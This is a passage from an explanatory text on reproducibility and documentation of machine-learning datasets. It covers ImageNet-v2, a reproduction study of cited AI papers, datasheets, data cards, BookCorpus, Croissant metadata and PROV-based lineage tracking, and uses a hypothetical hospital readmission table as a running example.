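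They then estimated how the models would have scored if the true frequencies had matched. This correction reduced the drop from 11.7 points to about 3.6, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. It also weakened the evidence about overfitting. On the adjusted scores, a one-point gain on the old test corresponds to a gain of about one point on the new test, rather than clearly more than one.

The remaining 3.6 points could have several causes. Some workers select more pictures than others regardless of what the pictures show, which adds noise that the correction ignores. Workers' standards may also have changed over the years. The original images had passed the standards of both periods, but the new ones had passed only the later standard. Models may also really have adapted to the old images, or the new photographs may differ in some way nobody has identified.

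### Images with more than one correct label

A later explanation concerns ImageNet's scoring, which accepts only one label per picture, so a model that answers "desk" for a picture labelled "laptop" is marked wrong even if both are visible. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues compared expanded sets of labels in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) and found that about 48% of the ImageNet-v2 pictures had more than one valid label, against 16% of the original ones. Across the 315 models they tested, scores fell on ImageNet-v2 by about 6 to 14 points under the usual scoring, by 0 to 11 points when any valid label counted as correct, and by 0 to 6 points on a measure that also checks whether a model finds all the valid labels.

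However, different people produced the expanded labels for the two sets, and they may have differed in how readily they added a label. Anzaku and colleagues mention an earlier team that examined 1,000 pictures from each set and found multiple labels in 30% of the original images and 34.4% of the new ones, a difference of about four points instead of 32. One also cannot simply add the explanation about multiple labels to the one about selection frequency, because workers may pick cluttered pictures less often.

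### What instructions cannot pass on

ImageNet-v2 shows the limits of written procedures more than a failure to document them. Recht and colleagues had the source, the search method and the task instructions, but still found it "astonishingly hard" to obtain an equivalent set of pictures. They think the main difficulty came from the workers' judgement, since many categories have no exact definition.

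Engstrom and colleagues measured the original images using the same on-screen task as Recht and colleagues, but paid workers more and admitted only those with a good record. The images' average selection frequency was 71% in Recht's study and 85% in Engstrom's. If the same task gives such different results for the same images, more instructions are unlikely to help much.

After the rebuild, Engstrom and colleagues could test their explanation because Recht and colleagues had released their code and individual votes. Dataset makers can avoid having to repeat the collection process by collecting more data than they need, splitting it at random and keeping one part hidden for several years. The hidden part then provides a fresh test set from the same process. Recht and colleagues knew of no such reserve for ImageNet.

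### Thirty well-known AI papers

Most published AI results come from applying new methods to existing datasets, so reproducing them doesn't usually require collecting new data. For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues selected 30 highly cited papers, ten each from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They set aside eight that needed data or hardware they could not obtain, and spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the other 22 without contacting the original authors.

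The team treated each combination of a method and a dataset as one experiment. An experiment succeeded if it gave the same numbers as the original or supported the same conclusion. A paper counted as partly reproduced if only some of its experiments succeeded.

| What the authors had shared | Papers | Reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
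| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The team therefore reproduced at least part of 86% of the papers with code and data, but only 33% of those with data alone. These percentages come from so few papers that one more failure would have lowered the 86% to 71%. The standard 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 49% to 97% for papers with code and data and from 15% to 58% for those with data alone.

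The team reached the 40-hour limit on 12 of the 22 papers and completed every experiment in only three. Some papers may therefore have counted as failures only because they were long or difficult, and others as successes based on a few experiments. The researchers also note that highly cited papers may be unusually good.

Gundersen and colleagues cite two other attempts, which gave different results. Arvan, Pina and Parde studied eight papers on language processing, all with public code and data, and had a success rate of only 25%. Raff tried to reimplement the methods of 255 machine-learning papers from their descriptions. His success rate was 63.5%, and it rose to 84% with help from the original authors, who evidently still had much of the information missing from their papers.

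### Why problems with data did more harm than problems with code

Gundersen and colleagues listed the problems they met in the 22 papers. The table compares the four that concerned the data with some that concerned the code.

| Problem | Papers with the problem | Of these, not reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset online did not match the one in the paper | 5 | 5 |
| The authors used part of a dataset but did not say which part | 1 | 1 |
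| The authors did not share the preprocessed data | 4 | 3 |
| The authors did not describe the split into training, validation and test data | 4 | 4 |
| The authors shared code for the method but not for the experiment | 5 | 1 |
| It was unclear which version of the code they had used | 3 | 0 |
| The authors did not give the settings for random numbers | 4 | 0 |
| The code was poorly documented | 1 | 0 |

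The data problems are hard for outsiders to solve. If the online file has changed since the paper appeared, someone rebuilding the experiment cannot tell whether a different result comes from the file or from a mistake in the new code. If the original team used 5,000 out of 20,000 images, nothing in the full set shows which 5,000. If they cropped or altered the images first, others have to guess the steps and their order. If the split between training and test data is unknown, a new team may test the model on easier or harder cases than the original team did.

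Bad documentation of code is less serious, because a researcher can run an untidy, uncommented program and work out its steps, even if that takes a few days. Two papers in the study came with compiled programs, which run but don't show their steps, and the team reproduced neither. Shared code can also document the data. If a script loads a file, deletes some rows and divides the rest, it records the preprocessing and the split even if the paper mentions neither.

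The comparison between data and code is less fair than it looks, though. Most of the code problems could arise only in the seven papers that had shared code, and the team reproduced six of those, so almost any flaw in shared code would appear harmless. Data problems could also occur in the 15 papers without code, most of which the team could not reproduce anyway. Gundersen and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pointed to data problems, but it used 20 kinds of problem to explain the results for only 22 papers, and they did not test it on any others. The study gives a plausible reason to describe data with particular care, but it cannot show how much that would help.

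### Reproducible and reliable results

All 22 papers are at least ten years old, and sharing code and data has since become more common. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to read 56,800 papers published at five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Among the papers with experiments, the share that linked to code and used openly available data rose from 11% to 64%. The share that did neither fell from 29% to 4%.

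From these figures they estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. They did not rerun any experiments. For 2024, they took the 64% of papers with code and open data and assumed that 86% of those were reproducible. They added the 27% with open data alone and assumed a rate of 33%:

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64

The rates of 86% and 33% come from Gundersen and colleagues, so the estimate for the whole field depends on seven papers in one group and 15 in the other. Using the ends of the confidence intervals instead gives a figure for 2024 anywhere from about 35% to 78%. Coakley and colleagues call their estimate "highly uncertain". The increase in sharing is much better established than the increase in reproducibility.

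Several conferences introduced checklists that ask authors about code, data and methods, but Coakley and colleagues found no sign that these sped up the overall improvement in reporting. At four of the five conferences, the share of papers that described how they had split their data tended to fall after the conference introduced a checklist or similar guideline. In some cases this trend covers only two or three years, so it may not last. The decline could still matter, because an undescribed split was one of the problems that Gundersen and colleagues found only in papers they could not reproduce.

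The measure of openness is also lenient. A paper's code counts as open if the paper mentions a link, even if the link is broken or the code is incomplete. Its data counts as open if it comes from a well-known public dataset. A paper built on the untraceable Kaggle stroke table could meet both criteria. If its code worked, anyone could download the table and reproduce the published accuracy, but the result would still not be a reliable guide to strokes.

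A result is reproducible if other people can obtain it again from what the authors shared, and reliable if it holds for the patients, pictures or texts it is supposed to describe. Rerunning code on the same data can reveal a typing error in a table or a result that depended on luck, but not wrong labels or a badly chosen sample, because the second run uses the same labels and sample. Gundersen and colleagues add that the code may also contain an error, which every later run will repeat.

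A reliable result can also be impossible for outsiders to reproduce. The doctor who ran the six-month trial may have excellent evidence about her own patients, but if privacy rules prevent her from releasing their records, no outsider can repeat her calculation. About 9% of the 2024 papers with experiments used data that were not open, and Coakley and colleagues accept that some of these datasets should stay closed.

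## Documents written for people: datasheets, data statements, labels and cards

Papers on intensive-care patients often left out the age at which a patient counts as an adult, although stating it would have taken half a line. The authors may not have realised that anyone needed it. Since 2018, several groups have tried to prevent such omissions by giving dataset makers standard questions to answer or headings to fill in.

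### Datasheets

Gebru and colleagues borrowed the datasheet from the electronics industry, where manufacturers publish one for every component, with its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Engineers need this information because a small flaw in a capacitor can cause serious trouble in the circuit around it. A dataset is like a component in that other people build on it.

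The comparison works less well for test results. International standards specify how to test a component, so two laboratories should get about the same figures for the same capacitor. Dataset makers rarely have results from such tests to report, and a datasheet for a dataset is mostly their own account of the data.

The questions fall into seven groups:

| Group | Examples of what the makers have to answer |
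|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did they create the dataset, and who paid for it? |
| Composition | What does each row represent, and is the dataset a sample of something larger? |
| Collection process | How did they choose the sample, and did the people in it consent? |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What did they change, and did they keep the raw data? |
| Uses | Which tasks is the dataset unsuitable for? |
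| Distribution | Who can get the dataset, and under what licence? |
| Maintenance | Who looks after it, and how will users learn of corrections? |

A datasheet is meant for the makers of a dataset as well as its users. Gebru and colleagues recommend that makers read all the questions before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans. If the hospital team had read the maintenance questions first, it might have decided how to announce a correction before it had to correct the ward codes.

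Gebru and colleagues revised the questions after testing them with product teams at two large technology companies. The teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the final version spreads them across the other sections. Gebru and colleagues also followed lawyers' advice to ask for facts instead of asking whether the makers complied with the law.

The preprocessing questions cover the steps, the raw data and the software, but not the reasons for the steps. The hospital team could therefore answer all of them correctly without mentioning that the analyst had assumed the high creatinine values were typing errors.

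### Data statements

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 to document whose language a dataset contains. A data statement describes the variety of language in the dataset, the people who spoke or wrote it, and the people who annotated it. It also explains why the makers chose these texts and, for recorded speech, describes the quality of the recordings.

*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) explains that documentation lets users compare the people in the data with the people who will use the finished system. The annotators matter too, because someone who doesn't know a dialect may label it wrongly.

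A good data statement can still hide differences within a collection. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) cites XTREMESPEECH, a dataset of extreme speech in four languages from four countries. Its documentation is otherwise exemplary, but it describes the collection as a whole. For the Kenyan part, agreement between annotators was only 0.13, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators would agree on half of the examples by chance, a score of 0.13 means they agreed on 56.5%. A developer building a filter for Kenya needs that figure more than an average for all four countries.

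### Nutrition labels

Holland and colleagues designed the dataset nutrition label for data specialists who have to decide quickly whether a dataset suits them. Like the label on a food packet, it presents a few facts in a fixed format. The 2018 prototype has seven modules, of which only the first is compulsory:

- Metadata, such as the file's size, licence and percentage of empty cells
- Provenance, which means the source, a contact person and the version history
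- A written description of each column
- Basic statistics for each column
- Charts showing how two columns relate
- Synthetic data from a statistical model of the dataset
- Correlations with an outside source, such as a census

Software can produce the statistics and charts from the file, so an outsider can make a partial label for a dataset even if its makers have disappeared. But these modules describe only the finished rows. For the hospital's table, the label would show no empty cells in the blood-pressure column, because the team had filled them all, and a chart would show a spike at the median. A careful reader might suspect filled-in values, but nurses who round their readings can also cause spikes. None of the modules covers what the makers deleted or altered.

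The label later relied less on statistics. In *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)*, Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2022) concluded from data practitioners' feedback that one fixed label could not serve everyone, because practitioners usually had a particular use in mind and looked for problems relevant to it. In the second version, a user selects an intended use and a type of prediction, and the label displays matching alerts. The colour of each alert shows whether a remedy is known. Many of the alerts come from written answers to questions taken from datasheets.

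For a user who selected "risk score for a kidney clinic", such a label could include a warning that the patients with the highest creatinine are missing. But someone would have to know about the deletion and think of that use to write the warning. The insurer that read the hospital's labels as a measure of illness would probably not have found its use on the list. Chmielinski and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot identify every possible use. The third version of the label, which the Data Nutrition Project develops, still focuses on a user with a specific purpose.

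### Data cards

In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) describe a format they developed over two years at Google, where they helped 12 teams write 22 cards. People in their studies complained that transparency documents were hard to understand because they were dense and assumed technical knowledge. Data cards are therefore meant for people who decide whether to use a dataset, including reviewers who will never open the dataset itself.

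The template covers 31 themes and arranges the answers in layers, so readers can stop when they know enough. For sensitive information about people, the overview lists the types in the dataset, such as age or religion. The next layer records whether the makers collected each type on purpose or whether others could infer it. The most detailed layer explains why the makers included the information and how that might affect later use. Pushkarna and colleagues found that overview questions were the easiest to answer and the least useful. Questions about reasons were the hardest, because people had to put unspoken knowledge into words.

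The part on cleaning is unusually thorough. For missing values, makers report which columns had gaps and how many, how they handled them, which other methods they considered, and why they chose theirs. They also provide charts of the data before and after. Similar questions cover outliers, which would include the hospital's high creatinine values.

One of the Google teams had labelled the apparent age of people in photographs, and nearly 40% of the labels were "unknown". Internal reviewers who read the card could not tell whether that was acceptable. The discussion showed that such a share was fairly typical for this kind of data, and that 30% of the boxes drawn around people covered less than 1% of the picture, so the team added this explanation to the card. Another team spent about 20 hours on the card for a set of biographies and rethought some of its design decisions as a result. These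 cases are encouraging, but the people who designed the cards selected and reported them, and did not compare these teams with teams that wrote no card.

The four proposals can be compared by what they record about the pipeline:

| Document | Collection | Cleaning and preprocessing | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Source, sampling, dates, consent | A description, the raw data and the software | For missing values and splits, but not for cleaning |
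| Data statement | Speakers, annotators and language variety | Not its main concern | For the choice of texts |
| Nutrition label (2018) | Source and version history | No module | None |
| Data card | Sources, with rules for including and excluding data | Method and affected columns for each change | For each change, with the alternatives |

The proposals also differ on automation. Gebru and colleagues oppose it because they want dataset creators to reflect on their work as they write. Holland and colleagues use it to produce statistics. The readers in Pushkarna's studies wanted software to calculate some entries but objected strongly to automating those that contain assumptions or reasons. These positions are compatible if software calculates figures such as the number of deleted rows and analysts explain why they deleted them.

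### The same datasheet entry written twice

Even a good question can get a useless answer. Suppose the hospital team fills in the preprocessing part of a datasheet twice:

| Subject | Vague version | Version that another person could repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | We excluded ineligible patients. | We exported 8,000 stays and removed 320 because the patient died within 30 days of discharge. This left 7,680. |
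| Creatinine | We removed implausible values. | We deleted 40 stays with a creatinine value above 600 micromoles per litre. The analyst took these for typing errors and did not check with the laboratory. This left 7,640. |
| Labels | Clinical experts labelled the outcomes. | Two nurses each read the charts for the 900 stays that led to a return within 30 days. They marked a return as avoidable when in doubt. The senior nurse settled 140 disagreements by the same rule. All other stays have the label 0. |
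| Age | We grouped some variables. | We replaced age at admission with ten-year bands, starting with 0–9 and ending with 90 and over. |
| Blood pressure | We handled missing data by standard methods. | 600 stays had no systolic reading at admission. We entered 128, the median of the other 7,040. An extra column marks these stays. |
| Raw data | The original data are stored securely. | The hospital keeps the original export. Researchers with ethics approval can apply to use it. |
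| Software | Code is available on request. | The script published with this table performs every step except the labelling, in the order given here. |

Both versions are true, and a hurried editor might accept either. Suppose a second hospital wants to add its own patients to the table, and its analyst takes "ineligible patients" to mean children. She keeps the people who died within 30 days and labels them 0 because they never came back. Some of the sickest patients now have the same label as people who recovered, and a model trained on the merged table may learn that signs of severe illness mean a low risk of return. From the detailed version, she would have known to remove the patients who died.

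A developer at a kidney clinic might be reassured to read that the team removed implausible values. But if he read the figure of 600, he would see a problem, because he sees such values every week. He could then look for another dataset or apply for the original export, which still contains the 40 stays missing from this one.

The labelling rule matters to anyone who compares hospitals. Suppose the table has 340 avoidable returns, or 4.5% of the 7,640 stays, and the nurses disagreed about 100 of them. A hospital that settled such disagreements the other way would have counted only 240 of the same returns, or 3.1%. A health official who knew only that "clinical experts" had made the labels could conclude that the first hospital gave worse care.

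The effect on blood pressure is smaller. A researcher studying blood pressure can use the extra column to exclude the 600 invented readings, about 8% of the total. With the vague version, she would count them as measurements.

The detailed entry records the mistake about creatinine but doesn't correct it. It also doesn't show whether the team split the data by stay or by patient, because that question belongs to the part on composition. The sentence about typing errors is there only because the team volunteered it, whereas a data card would have included a prompt for it.

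### What a late datasheet found in BookCorpus

Dataset makers can write a detailed entry only while they remember what they did. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Bandy and Vincent, two outsiders, answered a datasheet's questions about BookCorpus, a collection of self-published e-books, some six years after its release. Its makers, at the University of Toronto and MIT, had published a short paragraph about it and six summary statistics. Google had used BookCorpus to train the influential language model BERT, and OpenAI had used it for its GPT models.

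| As the makers described it | As Bandy and Vincent found it |
|---|---|
| 11,038 books | 7,185 different books and 3,853 extra copies |
| Only books of more than 20,000 words | 655 files with fewer words, and 98 empty files |
| Free books from the web | Many books with notices that forbade redistribution |
| 16 genres, including 2,865 romance novels | Romance made up 26% of the files, compared with 16% of the books listed on the source website in 2021 |

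About 35% of the files were repeats. The duplicates that Bandy and Vincent describe in detail were in different genre folders, which suggests that the collectors downloaded the books by genre and did not compare the folders.

A notice telling readers who had not bought the book to get their own copy appeared 788 times, and one prohibiting redistribution even for non-commercial purposes appeared 111 times. Bandy and Vincent conclude that distributing the collection violated the restrictions on many books, but leave the legal details to copyright experts. The authors had made their books free to read but had not agreed to this use.

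The finding about romance is less certain than the finding about duplicates, because the comparison uses the website's catalogue from about seven years later, without the adult titles that the site hides by default. A large share of romance still matters to developers because some of these novels contain explicit scenes, and a model trained on them may produce similar text for people who did not ask for it.

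Bandy and Vincent could not establish when the makers collected the books, which of them did the work, or whether they had kept the raw text. Someone had removed the opening and closing pages from some books but not others, without recording the rule. The version divided into sentences contained about 985 million words, while the book files contained only 812 million. The empty files probably explain part, but not all, of the difference.

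Most of these discoveries came from inspecting the files, and a researcher without a datasheet could have made them. The two researchers used the questions to decide where to look, including at matters such as consent that a search for errors would have missed. If the makers had answered the question about redundancies when they released the collection, they could have found most of the duplicates by comparing the file names.

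### Documentation debt

Bandy and Vincent took the term "documentation debt" from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which uses it for datasets that are undocumented and have become too large to document afterwards. The idea comes from software development, where "technical debt" means the extra work a team faces later because it rushed. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) argues that this debt compounds like financial debt, and that depending on poorly maintained data can be a greater burden than depending on poorly maintained code.

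The hospital's creatinine cut-off shows why late documentation takes more work. On the day of the deletion, the analyst could have explained it in a minute. A year later, she would have to reread her script. After she leaves, somebody has to compare the table with the hospital's records to find that patients are missing. Once the insurer has merged the table with another and published the result, a correction also has to reach people the hospital doesn't know. Pushkarna and colleagues saw the same thing at Google, where teams found it easier to write a card for a new dataset than for an old version, often because people had forgotten the details.

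Bender and colleagues propose budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much data as that budget is enough to document. This would have severely limited the developers of language models, who wanted as much text as they could get. The largest collection that Bender and colleagues list was 745 gigabytes, and researchers have since searched 46 terabytes of training text for exam questions.

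Such searches weaken the claim that a dataset can be too large to document, at least for its contents. Software can count duplicates in a huge corpus years after its release, but it cannot recover why the makers chose a filter or whether the writers consented. The argument for budgeting early for documentation is strongest for this information.

### Versions for particular fields

Fabris and colleagues set out to fill gaps in documentation across fairness research, where they identified 226 datasets in 558 papers. They didn't have time to write a full datasheet for each, so they wrote datasheets and nutrition labels for only the three most popular and created a shorter format, the data brief, for all 226. A brief covers a dataset's purpose, its columns, any sensitive attributes, how people labelled it, and the tasks it suits. They also contacted people who knew the datasets, and 79 replied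 with comments.

Collecting the briefs in one place makes suitable datasets easier to find. One face dataset had been presented as only the second with race labels, although at least four others already had them. A brief is too short for someone to reproduce a dataset's pipeline from it, but it can keep a researcher from choosing the wrong dataset or building an unnecessary one.

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) addresses another gap by proposing a security section for datasheets and for model cards, which are similar documents for trained models. One danger is poisoning, in which an attacker plants or alters training data to change how a model behaves. In an interview study that Appel cites, 24% of practitioners had not heard of any of the common attacks the interviewers mentioned. A required section would at least make such practitioners aware of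 the subject, but they may not know enough to fill it in well. Pushkarna and colleagues warn that too much disclosure can help attackers, so some answers may have to stay internal.

Medicine has several forms of its own, including TRIPOD+AI for studies of prediction models and Healthsheet (Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) for health datasets. *Biomedical Data Manifest* (Bottomly, Suciu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the existing templates, including Healthsheet, are still too burdensome for laboratories. Most large biomedical datasets come from people who were studying a disease and had no machine-learning model in mind. Templates designed by machine-learning researchers include questions about benchmark results and other matters that depend on whoever later trains a model. These questions add to the work of the people who produced the data and make them responsible for decisions that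 are not theirs.

The researchers merged the questions from Healthsheet, data cards and a third template, DescribeML, into 136 fields, then cut these to 100 by removing repeats and questions about models. They asked staff at five cancer research centres to rate 83 of the fields, leaving out 17 that contained general information. Three of the 23 people whose responses they used had never heard of metadata or the other data-management terms in the survey, and skipped the ratings.

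People who managed or analysed data considered 48 fields relevant, and laboratory scientists and clinicians considered 33 relevant. The two groups agreed on 27, but only 12 of those were clear to at least 95% of the people in both groups. The final manifest still has 71 fields because it includes the 17 general fields and the 54 that at least one group found relevant.

Bottomly and colleagues make a good case for moving benchmark scores to a model card, since many models can be trained on one dataset. Their view that questions about labelling are largely irrelevant to general-purpose datasets is weaker. It may hold for a table of laboratory measurements, but the hospital's nurses decided what counted as avoidable before anyone trained a model, and only the hospital can explain their rule.

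### One template or many

The case for a general template is that people can compare datasets from different fields and find the same information in the same place. Pushkarna and colleagues saw this consistency lost at Google when teams deleted or reworded questions that did not suit their dataset and others copied the altered cards. The copies lacked some questions that were relevant to the later datasets and repeated errors from the original answers.

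Supporters of field-specific templates reply that a general form includes questions that do not apply to their field and leaves out important ones. Bottomly and colleagues found that even a basic term like "instance" meant a single observation in Healthsheet but a group of attributes in DescribeML. A hospital that has to report its number of instances might count stays, patients or something else. Gebru and colleagues also expect dataset makers to adapt the datasheet questions, and write that there is no "one-size-fits-all" approach.

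The evidence is inconclusive. Google is only one company, and the biomedical survey recorded the opinions of about 20 people. Neither team tested whether readers made fewer mistakes with one kind of template than with another.

A shared core with additions for each field seems most reasonable, because many of the most serious omissions are not specific to any field. Datasets of photographs, court records and blood tests can all lose rows during cleaning, and all need a labelling rule if people label them. Other details matter in only one field, such as accents in speech data or the time between a measurement and a stroke in medical data.

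The biomedical manifest goes further by adapting its display to each reader. Data managers can view the fields on lineage and updates first, while clinicians can start with those on intended use and clinical limits. This saves time, but the person best able to judge an entry could miss it. For instance, a kidney specialist might not look under lineage, where the creatinine cut-off belongs.

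## Machine-readable records and automatic capture of data history

If the hospital's analyst lowers the creatinine cut-off from 600 to 500 a week after the team finishes its datasheet, the script will delete more stays, but the datasheet will give the old figure until somebody remembers to change it. A description can also be wrong from the start, as the makers' account of BookCorpus was.

Prose documentation is also hard to search. A researcher looking for hospital data collected after 2015 may have to open hundreds of dataset cards, because each gives the dates in a different place or in different words. In *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) criticize datasheets and similar documents for lacking a standard structure and not working with the programs that load data. They propose a machine-readable record,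 written in a fixed format that software can check, search and act on. Software can also write parts of this record automatically.

### Croissant

The leading format is Croissant, published by the AI engineering consortium MLCommons. A Croissant file is a text file that accompanies and describes a dataset, usually without containing any of the data. Many of its terms come from Schema.org, a vocabulary that search engines already read, so people can find the dataset wherever it is hosted.

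*Croissant* (2024), the paper that introduced the format, divides it into four layers:

| Layer | What it covers | Entry for the hospital table |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset description | Name, licence, makers, version | Hospital returns, version 1.0.1 |
| Files | Location, format and hash of each file | One table, stays.csv |
| Record structure | Columns, their types and the file each comes from | One row per stay, six columns |
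| Meaning | Labels, and training and test parts | The last column is the label |

A shortened file for the hospital might look like this:

```json
{
  "@type": "sc:Dataset",
  "name": "hospital-returns",
  "version": "1.0.1",
  "distribution": [{
    "@type": "cr:FileObject",
    "@id": "stays.csv",
    "sha256": "9f2c..."
  }],
  "recordSet": [{
    "@type": "cr:RecordSet",
    "@id": "stays",
    "field": [{
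      "@id": "stays/avoidable_return",
      "dataType": ["sc:Integer", "cr:Label"],
      "source": {
        "fileObject": {"@id": "stays.csv"},
        "extract": {"column": "avoidable_return"}
      }
    }]
  }]
}
```

A program can use these lines to load the table and identify the column a model should predict, without special code. It can also give a warning if the column is missing or the file has changed. The lines do not record that the nurses chose "avoidable" when in doubt.

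MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024), an extension for responsible AI, lists 20 fields, including ones for how the makers collected the data, how they preprocessed it, how they filled in missing values, and how annotators produced the labels. But 19 of the 20 fields accept free text, and the other takes dates. Software can therefore check that an entry on missing values exists, but it would accept one as vague as "We handled missing data by standard methods."

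Since version 1.1 appeared in January 2026, makers have been able to record the history of a dataset, a file, a column or a single value in a standard form, according to MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026). For example, the hospital could link every label to the nurse who gave it. Makers can also attach standard codes for conditions of use, such as "non-commercial use only". The file only states these conditions, and a download program that doesn't check them will still deliver the data, so MLCommons (2026) exaggerates when it calls the format an "active enforcer" of such rules.

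About 700,000 datasets now have Croissant files, and common machine-learning frameworks can load data from them. That figure is a poor guide to how many datasets have a recorded history, because Hugging Face, Kaggle and other platforms generate the files automatically. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, warns in its 2026 guidelines that the platforms fill in only the core fields. A Kaggle table of unknown origin can therefore have a valid Croissant file.

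NeurIPS already required a Croissant file for new datasets, and in 2026 it began to require some of the responsible-AI information as well. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced the change in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*. Authors have to cover limitations, biases, sensitive information, source datasets, and the steps of collection, preprocessing and annotation. The conference may reject a submission without review if its file is invalid. This gives authors a strong reason to fill in the fields, but the automatic validator cannot check whether the entries are true.

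### What software can read from the files

The hospital could not use a platform's generator, because it would first have to upload its patients' records. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that writes the Croissant file on the data owner's computer. The program lists the files, computes their hashes and works out the type of each column. It took 13 seconds on a laptop to describe the full MIMIC-IV database, a newer version of the intensive-care records in the reproduction study. Writing a Croissant file by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes, even for an ordinary dataset.

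The program produced valid files for 24 of 25 datasets tested from NeurIPS 2025. Its column types matched those in the files submitted with the papers for 97.9% of the 235 columns compared, counting different kinds of number as the same type. On another 55 datasets, the agreement was 97.4%. The platforms' own generators sometimes did worse, for instance by treating identification numbers as text or producing an empty description for heart recordings.

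These percentages measure only whether the program can tell a date from a number, not whether it can recover a dataset's history, which it does not attempt. Al Attrach and colleagues distinguish between information that software can derive from the files and information that a person or an AI agent has to supply. The *RAI Metadata* page of Croissant Baker's manual gives a sample entry for data collection that names a hospital and a range of years, all of which the user has to type in.

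### Entities, activities and agents

The standard form for data history in Croissant 1.1 is the PROV model. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, adopted PROV in 2013, long before Croissant existed. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) builds every record from three elements. An entity is a thing with some fixed features, such as one version of a table. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened.

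The hospital's deletion of 40 stays with high creatinine could look like this in PROV's notation, with the prefixes left out:

```
entity(stays_7680)
entity(stays_7640)
entity(cleaning_script)
activity(delete_high_creatinine)
agent(analyst)
agent(hospital)

used(delete_high_creatinine, stays_7680, -)
wasGeneratedBy(stays_7640, delete_high_creatinine, -)
wasDerivedFrom(stays_7640, stays_7680)
wasAssociatedWith(delete_high_creatinine, analyst, cleaning_script)
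actedOnBehalfOf(analyst, hospital)
```

The activity used the table of 7,680 stays and generated the table of 7,640. The analyst carried it out for the hospital, following the cleaning script. The team could add the date and the cut-off of 600 as attributes of the activity.

Someone who finds a wrong value can follow these links backwards. Say the published table doesn't mark filled-in blood pressures. A doctor notices that stay 5,012 has a reading of 128, although she treated that patient for dangerously low blood pressure. She would trace the value as follows:

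1. The published table came from an activity that removed names and dates. The table before it also has 128 for this stay.
2. That earlier table came from an activity that filled in blood pressures. Before this activity, the cell was empty.
3. The record links the activity to the script, which inserts the median of the other readings. Nobody ever measured 128.

If the original export had also contained 128, she would know that the error happened before the pipeline began, perhaps when a nurse typed the reading into the wrong chart. The trace also requires the team to keep the intermediate tables and to use the same number for each stay throughout, neither of which PROV ensures by itself.

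Records from different organisations can be joined in one chain. Gil and Miles give the example of a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart. She follows the links from the article to the company that drew the chart, the employee who did the work, and the government dataset he used.

One relation, derivation, needs human judgement. PROV does not define when one thing derives from another, because an activity can use something that has no effect on the result. W3C's example is a painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas. Similarly, the hospital's script might open files from both sites but take rows only from the main one. A program that treated every opened file as a source would list the smaller site, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the table includes that site's patients.

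### Capturing lineage from running code

Few people would write a PROV entry by hand for every step, so researchers have built tools that do it automatically. *yProv4ML* (2025) describes one for machine-learning programs written in Python. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) explains that some tools, such as Vamsa and MLflow2Prov, capture information about a pipeline's design. The tool presented in that paper tracks the data through each step and lets developers query its history while they build the pipeline.

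A tool can do this by numbering the rows at the start and comparing the numbers before and after each step. If a step deletes rows, their numbers disappear. If it changes values, the numbers stay the same, and the tool links each row to its earlier version. If it merges two tables, as the insurer did, the tool links each new row to the rows it came from.

Finer tracking needs more storage. With 8,000 stays, six columns and five steps, a tool that tracks every cell may have to store 240,000 links, while one that tracks only rows would store 40,000. The in-memory tool does not track every cell. Row links would show that stay 5,012 passed through the step that filled in blood pressures, but the doctor would have to compare the tables to see that its blood pressure value had changed.

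These tools record only what passes through the code they monitor. If the analyst opens the table in a spreadsheet and deletes ten rows by hand, the log may show only that the next step started with a smaller file. The nurses read their charts outside the pipeline, so the log would contain their final labels but not their disagreements.

Even a complete log can fail to reveal that a script misread the data. Scheurer, Porzel and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Data Hospital* that the entry "NA" can mean a missing value, a category or a special code. In a column of two-letter country codes, for example, it stands for Namibia. If a script treats it as missing and deletes those rows, the log will show that rows with "missing" countries were deleted, and a reader will have no reason to suspect that the dataset has lost every row for Namibia.

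Scheurer and colleagues distinguish an audit trail, which documents what happened, from a replay, which repeats the recorded steps on a preserved copy of the raw data and compares the result. A replay can reveal the ten rows that the analyst deleted by hand, because its output will still contain them, but not the mistake about Namibia, which the script would repeat.

### Version numbers and hashes

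A replay is useful only if people can tell whether two files are the same. A version number is a label that the makers choose, and Croissant recommends three parts, as in 1.0.1, so that users can tell a small correction from a major change. A hash, the short code that exposed the copied fingerprint images, is computed from the file itself. Each covers some cases that the other misses:

| What happens | Version number | Hash |
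|---|---|---|
| The team corrects the ward codes but forgets to change the version | Stays the same | Changes |
| A user saves the same table with its rows in a different order | Stays the same | Changes |
| The team removes the old file from its website | Names a file that nobody can download | Can identify a surviving copy but cannot restore one |
| The analyst deletes kidney patients before the first release | Gives no sign of it | Gives no sign of it |

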